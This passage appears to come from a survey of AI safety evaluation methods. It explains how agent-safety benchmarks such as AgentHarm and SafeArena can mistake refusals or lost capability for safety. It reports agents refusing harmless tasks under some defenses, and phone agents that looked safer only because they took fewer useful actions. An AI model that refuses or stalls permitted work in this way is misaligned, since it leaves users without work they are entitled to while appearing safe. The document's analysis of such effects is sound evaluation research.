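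AgentHarm provides several of these measurements. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), one judge awards partial credit for progress on each task, and another checks every message the agent sends for refusals. An agent that refuses only after several tool calls still counts as having refused, so the refusal rate needs to be reported with the progress score. *AgentHarm* also reports the average score among runs without a refusal. But agents refuse different tasks, so that average covers a different set of tasks for each agent. Comparing two agents only on tasks that both attempted would reduce this problem.

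The same figures show why a score fell on harmless tasks. AgentHarm scores a refused harmless task as zero, so the overall score equals the share of tasks not refused times the average score on those tasks. If the overall score drops from 0.80 to 0.56 because the agent now refuses 30% of tasks, its average on the rest is still 0.80. The same drop with no refusals means that the average fell to 0.56 and the agent became less able. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) applied this comparison to several agent defenses and found that refusals caused much of the drop on harmless tasks.

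Counting refusals separately can also support a claim of restraint. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed fewer harmful tasks than other models and refused more than half of the harmful requests, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused.

Most benchmarks don't report enough to make these distinctions. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues cataloged, 24 report only safety results. They recommend comparing agents' safety at equal performance on harmless tasks.

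### From many models to one intervention

An evaluator can use the correlation between ability and a benchmark's safety scores across models to decide what to check. If safety scores usually rise with ability, a gain after an intervention may come from greater ability, and if they usually fall with ability, the gain may come from damage to the model. The correlation cannot establish what caused the gain in a particular experiment, because the models compared also differ in size, training data and developer. A large model damaged by an intervention is not equivalent to a small undamaged one, even if both have the same MMLU score.

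A benchmark can be unsafe to use alone even if its scores correlate weakly with ability. CrowS-Pairs correlated only 0.29 with ability, yet a model that guesses on every item gets its ideal score. Working chat models rarely do this, so comparing them would not reveal the weakness. A benchmark whose scores correlate very strongly with ability, such as WMDP, can still be useful. The unlearning method RMU sharply reduced hazardous biology knowledge while the MMLU average hardly moved. WMDP could help identify that change because the researchers tested the same model before and after unlearning and measured its general knowledge separately.

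The Brier score, a measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, shows how a number can work within one model and mislead across several. For a yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer is correct, let c be the model's confidence and a its actual accuracy at that confidence. The score, for which lower is better, is the average of

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05 because their accuracy differs. When comparing two ways to adjust one model's confidence without changing its answers, the second term can stay fixed, and the score then measures calibration. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier performance and accuracy across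 chat models. They warn that researchers often stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular.

For debiasing, compressing the original model would show how much a loss of ability alone improves the score. Tang and colleagues ran a similar control on phone agents. Across eight agents, general ability correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action at risky moments, but only at 0.24 with choosing the safe action when they did act. The researchers also removed the screenshots from some agents' input on 200 of the test cases. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, while failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Among the remaining relevant actions, the unsafe share barely changed, from about 20% to 18%, so nearly all of the apparent gain in safety came from agents taking fewer relevant actions when they couldn't see the screen.
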